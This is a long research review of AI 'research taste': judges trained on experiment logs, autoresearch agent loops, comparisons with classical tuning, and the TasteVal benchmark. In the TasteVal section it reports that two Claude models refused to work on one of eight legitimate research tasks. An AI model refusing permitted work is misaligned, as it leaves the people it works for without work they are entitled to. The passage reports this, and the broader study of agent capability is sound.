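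A university can't pay that, but a large AI company can. It is about 0.3% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. But the cost rises with the size of the trials, and a judge trained only on results from small models will miss effects that those models don't show. A few companies run the trials most relevant to the largest models and keep most of the results private, so anyone training a judge on public data has to rely on small models and old methods.

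### Learning from a laboratory's own records

Those companies already have the missing labels, because a team that runs hundreds of ablations records its failures as well as its successes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how much such records help. They gathered 2,653 of their own logged experiments on initial training, post-training and the speed of finished models. The experiments had used about 172,000 GPU-hours.

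They then asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each of several new changes would help, with and without past records in its prompt, and measured the rank correlation between its predictions and the true results. Across five sets of experiments, the average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when the model could read records from the same setup.

On one small model, Wang and colleagues compared supplying the experiment records with other ways to improve the predictions. Raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. Of the 13 language models they tried, the worst with records beat the best without them. At least for this kind of prediction, seeing the relevant experiments helped more than being a more capable model, as the usual picture of taste would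 suggest.

Records from other setups helped too, but less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 on five small language models. Experience can also mislead. A simple method that predicts from the most similar past changes predicted that a variant of an optimizer called Muon would improve a model, because such variants had mostly helped elsewhere. The variant made the model worse because the model's recipe already used Muon. Claude, with no records, predicted the loss almost exactly.

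Better predictions also improved the search, but by a smaller amount. In an eight-round search that could test 24 of 128 candidates, records from the same setup raised the best improvement by 15.8%, and records from other setups raised it by 11.6%. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) found a similarly modest benefit when a model chose which candidates a research agent should run. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when the model could read earlier solutions, and to 0.729 when it could also run small pilot experiments.

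Lin and colleagues, who worked with the same group at Amazon, used records to avoid most of the $16 million. They ran 100 experiments and gave the results to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which predicted the gain from any new proposal. They used those predictions as rewards to train a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose changes. At three points during training, they ran the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and added the results to its records, for 200 real runs in total. To prevent the collapse onto a few safe ideas, they gave a bonus to unusual proposals and ranked repeats below every valid new idea.

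They then tested each proposer on held-out tasks by running its proposals. The table shows the results for ordinary language models. The gain is in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

| Who proposed the changes | Average gain | Share of proposals that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 70.4% |
| The same, with 300 past results in its prompt | 4.0 | 40.8% |
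| The same, fine-tuned on the 300 past proposals | −12.2 | 71.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, with 300 past results in its prompt | 6.2 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on predicted gains | 17.1 | 39.2% |

The trained model's average gain was nearly three times that of GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model, even when GPT-6 Sol could read more records than the training had used. But when the two faced the same situation, the trained model did better only 52% of the time, so its advantage came from larger wins. About two in five of its proposals still hurt the model it was trying to improve. The runs were small, costing about $200 each, so the results are weak evidence about whether these gains would last in a large model.

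Lin and colleagues also trained a version whose predictor never received new results. Early in training, that predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end it was right 37% of the time, worse than chance, while a predictor that received new results was right 61% of the time. The fixed predictor's accuracy fell because training rewards whatever it overrates, so the proposals drift towards its mistakes. In one setup it overrated a harmful change to the optimizer, which went from 30% of the proposals to 79%. When the team tested the change and added the result to the records, its share fell to 8%.

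So a laboratory has to keep adding to its records by testing the ideas its judge rates highest, including some that will fail. Wang and colleagues recommend storing the starting recipe, the exact change and the outcome for every experiment, whether or not the change helped. They also warn that this could concentrate the advantage in organisations with large archives.

A log can still be misleading if a good idea failed because of a bug. Such failures seem to be uncommon on small tasks. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, two models each implemented the same 66 ideas, and 58 of the ideas scored nearly the same in both implementations. Large training systems have many more places where a bug can go unnoticed.

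### Where there is nothing to log

All these methods need something to count as the right answer. For recipe changes, a laboratory can produce thousands of answers a year, and training on them works to a degree. It is unclear whether a model trained this way would also choose better research problems. The evidence so far covers only transfer between similar settings, from one small language model to another or from one field's papers to another's, and even there part of the skill is lost.

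Researchers get very little feedback on their choice of problems. A team that finishes 20 three-month projects a year has only 20 outcomes to learn from, and can rarely tell what would have happened if it had worked on something else. Safety research on future systems may provide no such feedback for years. In both cases, the quickest feedback available is the opinion of experienced people. Students also learn this way, although the *TASTE* study found that experienced people often disagree.

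## Agents that propose, test and keep recipe changes

A program can propose a change to a training recipe, test it, and keep or drop it, because each test gives a score within minutes or hours. In 2026 several groups had language-model agents run this cycle. A few also compared the agents with blind methods on the same budget, which tests research taste more directly than asking a model which of two ideas is better.

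### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. It trains a small version of nanochat, his code for building a cheap chatbot. According to the project's README on GitHub, only three files matter. The first prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent does not change it. The second, `train.py`, contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, all of which the agent may change. The third, `program.md`, contains plain-English instructions that a person writes and revises.

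The agent then repeats these steps:

1. Read the instructions, the current training code and the log of earlier experiments.
2. Change the training code.
3. Train a model for five minutes, not counting start-up time.
4. Read the validation score.
5. If the score beats the best so far, save the new code as the starting point for the next experiment. Otherwise, go back to the old code.
6. Log the result and start again.

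The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text kept out of training, so lower is better. Unlike ordinary loss, it doesn't depend on how the recipe splits text into tokens, so scores remain comparable when the agent changes the vocabulary or architecture.

Autoresearch's five-minute runs allow about 288 experiments a day on one GPU, or 264 in the 22 hours that one of Shazeer's long runs took. Because the time is fixed, a change can improve the score either by making the model learn more from each batch or by getting through more batches. The same code therefore scores better on a faster GPU.

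Short runs also have the weakness seen with the GELU layer in Shazeer's table. In a March 2026 thread on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one commenter asked how anyone could know whether a change that helps in the first five minutes hurts the final result. The writer Gwern Branwen agreed that the method is greedy. He suggested fitting curves to the early results, running each candidate long enough to be fairly sure it is a dead end, and occasionally reviving an old candidate for a longer run.

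### What 700 trials found

Karpathy let the agent work for about two days on a 12-layer nanochat model. *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) reports that it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the validation loss. The gains added up when he combined the changes, and carried over to a 24-layer model. On the nanochat leaderboard, the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. If all 20 changes contributed equally, each saved about 0.6%.

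The hit rate was about 2.9%, close to the 3% in the earlier examples, but some of the 20 may have been luck. If all 700 changes had been useless, the first would still have had a one in two chance of setting a record, the second one in three, and so on. These chances add up to about six, so keeping every change that beat the best score would have meant keeping about six that did nothing. Twenty is clearly more than six, and luck alone would not have made the larger model faster. But the larger run tested all the changes together, so a few good ones could account for the whole 11%.

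In other runs, the agent did keep changes that scored well by luck. Garry's List reproduces a chart of an earlier run of 83 experiments, in which the agent kept 15 changes, mostly to the batch size, the learning rates and their schedules. One was a 5% warmup, a short period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises to its full value. Neither the warmup nor random seed 137 helped when the agent tried them again in a later session. A reader on GitHub quoted Karpathy as saying, "These things are fragile." A seed affects the score only through luck, so it should never have been a candidate, but the agent could edit any line of the file and kept changes based on the score alone.

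The later session began by applying earlier sessions' findings, including a batch half the size and one more layer. Halving the batch probably helped because it allows more weight updates in a five-minute run, which may matter less in a longer run. The agent then explored weight decay (a rule that shrinks large weights) and the starting values of the weights. Overall it lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, or 2.8%. A reader asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. This is a real risk, and the leaderboard result on a larger model is better evidence than the scores the agent was optimizing.

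### Who supplied the judgment

Karpathy chose the score and the time limit. He also wrote the starting recipe, so the agent began with code that an expert had tuned for months. The agent's gains are more impressive because he had presumably found the obvious improvements already, but starting from tuned code also meant that most small changes were harmless.

Some critics told Fortune (2026) that Karpathy had only rediscovered part of AutoML, the automatic search that Google, Microsoft and others had run for years. On Hacker News, he called a similar comment "wrong and short-sighted", because the agent learns from each result before choosing the next experiment and can rewrite the code in any way. But he conceded that without more specific instructions the agent defaults to something like hyperparameter tuning, and that he had thought of calling the project "autotune".

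In his second round, Karpathy gave the agent more specific instructions, telling it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the code behind the NanoGPT speedrun. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, 36 people had submitted 77 records to the speedrun by March 2026. The agent did more tuning, but with these instructions it also built and tested new architectural parts, and some of them helped. Karpathy named a "smear gate" and a "backout" skip connection. The time to match GPT-2 fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

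Both parts appear to have come from the speedrun. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a list of the contest's improvements, includes "Backout" and "Smear Module" among the changes that had already made training faster. People had invented and tested them, and Karpathy had pointed the agent to where they were. The agent picked some out, wrote them into a different program and tested which ones worked there. This saved Karpathy time and takes some taste to do well, but most of the judgment about where to look was his.

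### The same budget for an agent and a tuning program

One Hacker News commenter claimed that older tuning programs would have found most of the agent's changes much faster. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on the autoresearch task itself in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* Their study is the most direct of the few published comparisons between an agent and other search methods on the same recipe and budget.

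They gave nine methods 24 hours of training time each on one GPU, in five-minute runs, and repeated everything with three seeds. Some methods could adjust only 14 settings, such as the number of layers, the batch size and four learning rates. A program extracted these settings from Karpathy's training file, and the researchers set the range for each. Other agents could edit the code freely, as in autoresearch. The methods included random search and two established tuning programs that learn from results:

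- TPE sorts past trials into good and bad ones and tries settings that look more like the good ones. It is a form of Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next trial.
- CMA-ES draws candidates from a cloud of settings and keeps moving and reshaping the cloud towards those that score well.

The table shows some of the results, with the standard deviation across the three seeds after each score. The starting recipe scored about 0.991. Qwen3.5-27B is a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, and Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the strongest models when the study appeared.

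| Method | What it could change | Best bits per byte | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
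| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 together | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |

Random search got about a quarter of the improvement that TPE did. More than half of its trials crashed because the model didn't fit in memory, although each crash took less than 30 seconds. TPE soon learned which settings fit in memory. The Opus agent's trials crashed even less often, presumably because the agent could estimate from the code how much memory a model needs.

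Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the Opus agent still falls short of TPE. But the gap is 0.0002, and with three seeds each its uncertainty is about 0.0019, so the result is a tie. The agent did only as well as TPE even though it had extensive knowledge of language models and could change anything, while TPE used no such knowledge and could adjust only 14 numbers.

The Qwen agent that could change only the 14 settings did worse than random search. Its steps were about a twenty-fourth as long as those of random search, and it stayed near Karpathy's original values. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because the researchers turned off the model's ability to reason before answering and did not report a strong model under the same restriction. Still, it shows how prior knowledge can hurt, since the model apparently assumed the existing recipe was roughly right.

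The best result came from Centaur, which combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposed every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model received the proposal, the state of the search and the recent results, and could substitute its own proposal, which it nearly always did. With Opus 4.6, Centaur beat TPE by 0.0029, about twice the uncertainty, so the lead is probably real, but three seeds are too few to be sure. Ferreira and colleagues also reported that Centaur beat every other method with a model of only 0.8 billion parameters, but its margin over TPE was 0.0002, too small to count as a lead.

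These results count only training time, not the time the language models spent thinking. Including thinking time would favour TPE and CMA-ES, which need almost none.

In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, put an agent in charge of the tuning program. Standard Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model that predicts the score of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is, then picks the next trial by a fixed rule. Their agent, Sara, can accept, alter or ignore the suggested trial, and can narrow the search or change the rule partway through. They report that Sara matches the best Bayesian optimization when it has no prior knowledge of the problem, and does better when someone gives it hints about the problem in plain language. They tested it on a range of optimization problems, so the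 results are indirect evidence about training recipes.

### An agent without its history

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of loop, describes an agent as a policy, meaning a rule that uses past results to choose the next recipe to test. Random search ignores past results. TPE uses them but starts with no knowledge of the subject. A language model can use both past results and prior knowledge, so another way to find out how much its judgment depends on each is to withhold the past results.

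Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, did this as part of a larger study. They gave each of several agents a specialty, such as the optimizer, the data or the loss function, and had them share a log of every proposal, code change, score and crash. After the launch, no person chose or repaired an experiment. The agents worked on three public tasks:

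| Task | Trials | Improvements kept | Starting recipe | Final recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest for models under 16 megabytes (bits per byte, lower is better) | 900 | 36 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 |
| Nanochat with 12 layers (CORE, a score over several language tasks, higher is better) | 200 | 5 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 |
| CIFAR-10 image classification (seconds to reach 96% accuracy) | 97 | 4 | 26.36 | 25.15 |

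The gains differ mainly because some starting recipes left more room for improvement than others. The Parameter Golf recipe was the public state of the art, and 900 trials, each allowed ten minutes of training on eight H100 processors, improved it by 0.8%. On nanochat, an agent noticed that the attention layers used a slow method and rewrote them to use a fast one. Later agents used the time saved to train on more text, and the first large increase in text produced more than half of the 38.7% gain. On CIFAR-10, part of the saving came from skipping accuracy checks used only for logging.

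Across the three tasks, the agents kept 45 of 1,197 changes, or 3.8%. Nearly half the trials produced no valid score, because they crashed, ran too long, or broke the size limit or the accuracy requirement.

To test the effect of history, the researchers ran Parameter Golf for 200 trials without the log, keeping the same starting recipe and specialists. The agents could still see the current best score. The researchers also tried a single agent without a specialty, and ten agents with identical instructions. To measure how varied the proposals were, they grouped those with similar wording and calculated how many equally common ideas would give the same variety.

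| Arrangement | Improvements kept | Final bits per byte | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists, shared log | 16 | 1.0731 | 135 |
| Ten identical agents, shared log | 10 | 1.0745 | 41 |
| One agent with its own log | 14 | 1.0754 | 62 |
| Ten specialists, no log | 3 | 1.0774 | 122 |

Without the log, the specialists had almost as many ideas but kept only three, and they found no more to keep after the 75th trial. They still achieved a little under half of the total improvement, which is roughly what the model's general knowledge contributed here.

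Much of what the log gave agents was one fact, that the best recipe already took nearly all of the ten minutes the contest allows for evaluation. Agents without the log kept proposing changes that took too long, and about 62% of their trials hit the limit, compared with 19% for agents with it. A sentence in the instructions could have warned them about the limit. The log also helped in trials that stayed within the limit. Agents with it kept roughly 16 of 162 changes, about two and a half times the rate of agents without it, who kept 3 of 77. Ning and colleagues ran each arrangement only once. The gap between 16 and 3 is probably too large to be chance, but the differences among the three arrangements with a log may be due to chance.

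An experiment discussed on Hacker News gives a cruder sign that agents learn from results as they go. An agent with 16 GPUs tested about a dozen changes at a time and reached a given score in an eighth of the time an agent with one GPU needed, so it used twice as much GPU time in total. One explanation is that choosing a dozen changes at once is less efficient than choosing each after seeing the result of the last one.

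### Many agents at once

Several systems try to get more from the same number of experiments by organising the agents differently. AutoScientists, by Gao and colleagues, splits the work between three analysts, which study the log and propose experiments, and six agents that run them. The agents criticise one another's proposals on a shared forum before any experiment uses a GPU, and they keep a list of dead ends. They confirm narrow gains with a second seed. On the autoresearch task, AutoScientists needed 34 experiments to reach a score that took autoresearch 65 with the same language model.

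Gao and colleagues then started both systems from a recipe that AutoScientists had already improved. AutoScientists found seven more improvements and reached 0.9730, while autoresearch found none in 100 experiments. Autoresearch may have been worse at continuing from a recipe built by another system. The comparison also counts only experiments, and nine agents that hold discussions use more language-model time than one that doesn't. The extra time matters a lot when each experiment takes five minutes on one GPU, but hardly at all when it takes days on a large cluster.

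*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) arranges the log as a tree, with broad directions near the root and specific changes at the ends of the branches. One long-running agent, the coordinator, decides which branches to extend or abandon, and short-lived agents each test one change. After every test, the coordinator writes down what it learned and revises its summary of the broader direction. If a learning-rate change fails, for instance, the coordinator revises its summary of everything tried with the optimizer.

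Arbor is a system whose agents propose and test changes. On six tasks in model training, data generation and the software around agents, its average gain was more than 2.5 times that of Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, with the same budget. Arbor's agents see only the validation score while they search, and its coordinator accepts a change as the new best only if it also improves a separate test score. This filters out changes that help only on the validation set, but because the test score is used to choose changes, the final test scores are probably a little too high.

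Whether to give agents roles is less clear. In the Parameter Golf runs, ten identical agents had fewer distinct ideas than one agent working alone. But in *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that earlier versions of their system prescribed a form for each recipe, required approval for each experiment and used a central schedule. They found that these rules hindered stronger agents more than they helped, so they removed them and worked on making experiments easy to run.

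### A campaign on post-training

In Athanor, which ByteDance and its academic partners described in October 2026, agents take on a bigger job than tuning a small model. They start from Qwen3-4B-Base, which can continue text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions, and try to turn it into a useful general assistant. Each experiment can take hours. The stages of post-training use different losses, so the agents can't quickly compare recipes by loss and have to train a model and then run it on benchmarks.

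Zhou and colleagues ran four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs, for 104 hours. The campaign used about 3,300 GPU-hours and cost about $12,000, including the cost of running Claude. The agents submitted 500 jobs and asked for 255 full evaluations. They could see their scores on six benchmark tasks, but didn't know they were also scored on a second set that tested the same abilities with different questions. The researchers gave no advice and did not allow the agents to use a stronger model as a teacher.

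| Model | Six visible tasks | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' best model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Alibaba's official instruction-following version | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The agents' model is only level with the official one. The team measured the scores in the table after the campaign, with a longer limit on the models' answers. Under the measurement the agents used during the campaign, their model averaged 66.1 on the visible tasks and the official model averaged 66.4. But the results on the hidden tasks show that the agents had not just learned to score well on the tasks they could see. Stronger models had written much of the public training text the agents used, although nobody gave the agents a stronger teacher model.

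The campaign had no control that chose changes blindly. It compared the agents' result with a model that people made, so it shows that agents can do the job but not how much their choices of experiment contributed. Zhou and colleagues argue that an agent differs from a blind hill climber in two ways: its prior knowledge confines its proposals to a small promising region, and it can reason about why a change helped. The campaign's record supports the point about prior knowledge but also shows a drawback. Within the first hour, all four agents had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples, and the alternatives they tried later scored lower. The researchers thought the clearest limit on the agents was how few different ideas they tried, since four copies of one model start with the same prior knowledge.

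### Mostly known methods

Ning and colleagues found that their agents combined, transferred and repaired known techniques, and proposed nothing as structurally new as the original Transformer. They classed 157 of the 1,197 trials as architecture changes, such as a gate on the output of each attention head. The agents could search the web for ideas. Athanor's winning recipe also chained together established methods: fine-tuning on public examples, reinforcement learning, averaging the weights of different agents' models, and training a model on its own outputs. The agents contributed the order and the small adjustments that made these methods work together. After hour 21, every new best model combined training by several agents.

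Much human work on recipes, including Shazeer's gated layers, also recombines existing ideas, so recombination doesn't prove that agents lack taste. It does mean that their results depend on ideas from elsewhere, as in Karpathy's second round. No agent in these studies has produced a new component that the rest of the field then adopted.

The tests may also discourage originality. An unfamiliar design often needs its own settings and some debugging before it beats a well-tuned baseline, and a loop that drops any change that loses its first five-minute trial will rarely give it the time it needs. Si and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a model on experiment scores and it learned to repeat two safe changes. A human researcher can give an idea another week despite its score. None of these loops does that by default, although a person could write it into the instructions.

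### Research without a clean score

Karpathy argues that where results are easy to measure, people are now the bottleneck and should get out of the way. He also thinks that researchers at the large laboratories trust their own intuition too much. But he doesn't expect the same progress where results are hard to measure. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he said, as The Decoder reported. Ning and colleagues similarly consider their method a poor fit for questions whose evidence is subjective or that a program can't check.

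Athanor has a small example of the problem in a project that did have a score. The agents were good at catching training data that had the wrong format or length, or that was too easy or too hard, but they rarely checked whether the answers were correct. Wrong answers don't crash a job or show up in any single number, so nothing prompted the agents to look for them, and a careful researcher would have had to think of checking without being asked.

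## TasteVal, a test that measures taste as compute saved

In the agent loops so far, one agent had the ideas, wrote the code and read the results, so it is hard to tell how much of a good score came from judgment and how much from programming. TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research published in October 2026, tests judgment separately. The model under test, called the Researcher, decides which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carries them out for every model. The Researcher's score depends on the results. TASTE, by Baig and colleagues, instead measured how often a model agreed with experienced researchers, without running the proposals.

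### The tasks and the rules

TasteVal has eight tasks, which the team keeps secret so that no model can learn the answers in training. They include choosing text for training, training small language models, fine-tuning models that are already trained, predicting people's preferences, and making a model resist hostile prompts. The team required the best possible score on each task to be far better than what experts reach, so that models stronger than the experts still have room to improve. Before using each task, the team tried to cheat on it, both by hand and with AI agents.

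The instructions for one task left out of TasteVal are public. In this task, the Researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and has to pick 500 million of them to train a language model with 33.5 million parameters. It can change a few settings, such as the learning rate, but not the model or the training program. The score is the loss on clean text, averaged equally across the languages.

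The pool contains about 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and it includes cookie notices, menus, spam and nearly empty pages. The Researcher may delete words or lines, repeat documents, choose their order, and use existing language models to rate them, but it can't add text from elsewhere. It has to decide how much of the budget to give each language, how often to repeat documents in the scarce ones, and whether rating the documents improves the selection enough to justify the GPU time.

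In the published example, the Researcher starts with an unfiltered baseline that gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens. Filling the Zulu share requires going through all the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher then receives a report of the loss for each language and decides what to try next, perhaps fewer Zulu repeats or a spam filter.

The coding agent, called the Coder, is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, and nobody tells it whether it is working for a person or a model. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder reports what is missing instead of guessing. Its reports contain results but no advice or conclusions. Two other language models enforce these rules. One rejects descriptions that are too vague or that dictate the code, and the other rejects reports that give advice or reveal test scores. The Researcher sees only validation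 scores, and its final result is the test score of the submission it marks as official.

A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time on a single H100 or after 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Only time when the GPU is working counts towards the 40 hours, so a Researcher can think between experiments without using its compute.

For comparison, the team recruited 24 people with research experience related to their tasks, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the University of Oxford. It paid each person to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They had the same Coder and budgets as the models, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. A model that matches the baseline is therefore as good as the best of about three experts, a higher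 standard than a typical expert.

### Measuring saved compute

*TastyBench* had already described taste as a multiplier on compute in 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn turned this idea into a measurement:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the experts needed to reach a score ÷ GPU hours the model needed to reach it

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the team compares them at the weaker run's final score. Suppose the best expert finishes a 40-hour run with a score that the model reached after 20 hours. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If instead the model finishes a 40-hour run with a score that the expert reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25x. The team combines the multipliers across runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a model that needs a quarter of the experts' compute on one task and four times as much on another gets 1x overall.

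This comparison works badly for models far from the experts' level. Every model that finishes below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier, and a model that passes the expert's final score gets no credit for improving further. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4, the experts, and Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting as reference points. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, treating the experts as if they had come out with Opus 4.8, and then convert the result.

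For example, if a model needs half as much compute as GPT-4, and the experts are 20 times as efficient as GPT-4, the model's multiplier is 2 × 1/20, or 0.1x. To estimate how much more efficient one reference is than the next, the team uses models close enough in ability to both. This ratio varied up to ninefold between tasks, so the multipliers of the oldest models are rough.

A separate performance multiplier ignores compute and measures only how good the final result is:

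performance multiplier = (model's score − starting score) ÷ (experts' score − starting score)

The starting score comes from a crude solution the team wrote for each task. A model that improves on that score half as much as the experts did has a performance multiplier of 0.5x, and one that improves on it 1.5 times as much has 1.5x.

### The best model and the best experts

The team tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, six times on each task. The table shows some of the results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

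| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
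| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' compute. If every trial took the same compute and only the quality of choices differed, that would be like raising the hit rate from 3% to about 7%. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1, so the evidence that Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 beat the experts is weak. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks.

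Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to work on one of the eight tasks. Leaving that task out for every model hardly changes these two models' results (2.25x and 1.68x). An AI auditor checked submissions for rule violations, such as training on the validation set, and people confirmed each case. It flagged none of the official submissions from the four strongest models.

Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) warns that the 2.3x figure does not mean the model is 2.3 times better than a researcher at research in general. It adds that the 24 experts may not represent the most experienced researchers. With about three people per task, one exceptional expert could have changed the baseline a good deal, and the team found large differences between the people it tested.

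### Doubling every three months, or every fifteen

The compute multiplier rose about 85-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, and most of the rise was recent. Among models that were at the frontier when released, it doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and has doubled every 3.0 months since (1.7 to 5.0). It rose from 0.28x for GPT-5.2 to 2.30x for Opus 5.5 in a little over nine months, which is about three doublings and matches the recent rate.

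To find the turning point, the team tried each model's release date and chose the one where using two separate trends improved the fit most. This was 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out. Repeating the analysis on resampled data gave the same date 48% of the time and the date of a nearby release in most other cases. The median doubling time was between 2.5 and 3.0 months in every variation the team tried, including comparing every model directly with the experts and dropping the two newest models.

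Faster overall progress in AI doesn't explain the whole change. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since.

The three-month figure got the most attention. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), it is one reason Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved his likely date for self-improving AI from 2028 to 2027.

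Final scores have not accelerated in the same way. The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) across the whole period, with no statistically significant break in the trend. The most likely break was again at GPT-5.2, but chance alone would produce one that large about 12% of the time.

Both trends can hold because scores rise quickly at the start of a run and then flatten, so the last improvements take most of the hours. For a model that falls short of the experts, multiplying its compute multiplier by 40 gives the number of hours the experts needed to match its final score:

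| Model | Final score, with the experts at 1 | Hours the experts needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.22 | about 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | about 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | about 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.01 | about 34 |

The hours are approximate because the two multipliers average the runs differently and some comparisons go through GPT-4 or Opus 5. Still, the score rose by 0.31 both from o1 to GPT-5 and from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.8. The first gain was worth about two hours of the experts' time and raised the compute multiplier 1.7-fold, while the second was worth about 22 hours and raised it threefold. Steady progress in final scores can therefore produce an accelerating compute multiplier once models reach the flat part of the curve.

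So at least part of the break in December 2025 may come from the shape of these curves rather than a sudden improvement in judgment. The team also recalculated everything as though the runs had stopped earlier and found that shorter budgets gave longer doubling times, which fits this explanation. For budgets of 10 hours or more, though, the doubling time stayed within the original interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months.

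The compute multiplier is still useful, because a researcher who reaches the same result in half the GPU hours frees the rest for other experiments. But on the same runs, Opus 5.5's advantage over the experts seems much larger when expressed as 2.3 times the compute efficiency than as a 14% better final score.

### How models and experts used their hours

The experts proposed an average of 49 experiments per run, while Opus 5.5 proposed 24 and Fable 5.1 about the same. The experts usually changed one thing per experiment and gave up on about five experiments before they finished. Fable 5.1 put several training runs into each experiment and cancelled fewer than one experiment per run, usually because of a bug.

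The models were worse at deciding whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest people used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between repeat runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. This probably did little harm here because the team designed the scoring to have low noise. On a noisier problem, the same habit would add many useless changes to a recipe.

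Newer models were better at improving late in a run. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their test score after the 30th GPU hour, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often found one solution that worked and spent the rest of the run adjusting its settings.

To see how original the work was, the team had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models:

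- **Tuned** submissions follow an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- **Composed** submissions combine published parts in a new way.
- **Modified** submissions change the structure of at least one published part.
- **Invented** submissions contain at least one part that does not exist in the literature.

It classified none of the 540 as invented, nor any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best tenth of runs. Most submissions from runs below 0.5x were tuned, and most from stronger runs were composed. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 of any model's submissions was modified.

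Of the human submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the experts invented nothing either. Forty hours on one GPU may be too short for a new component to beat a well-tuned old one, and Shazeer's gated layers would probably count only as modified. The result shows that models can match experts on these tasks without inventing anything, but it gives no evidence about how they would compare on problems that need an invention.

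### More thinking between experiments

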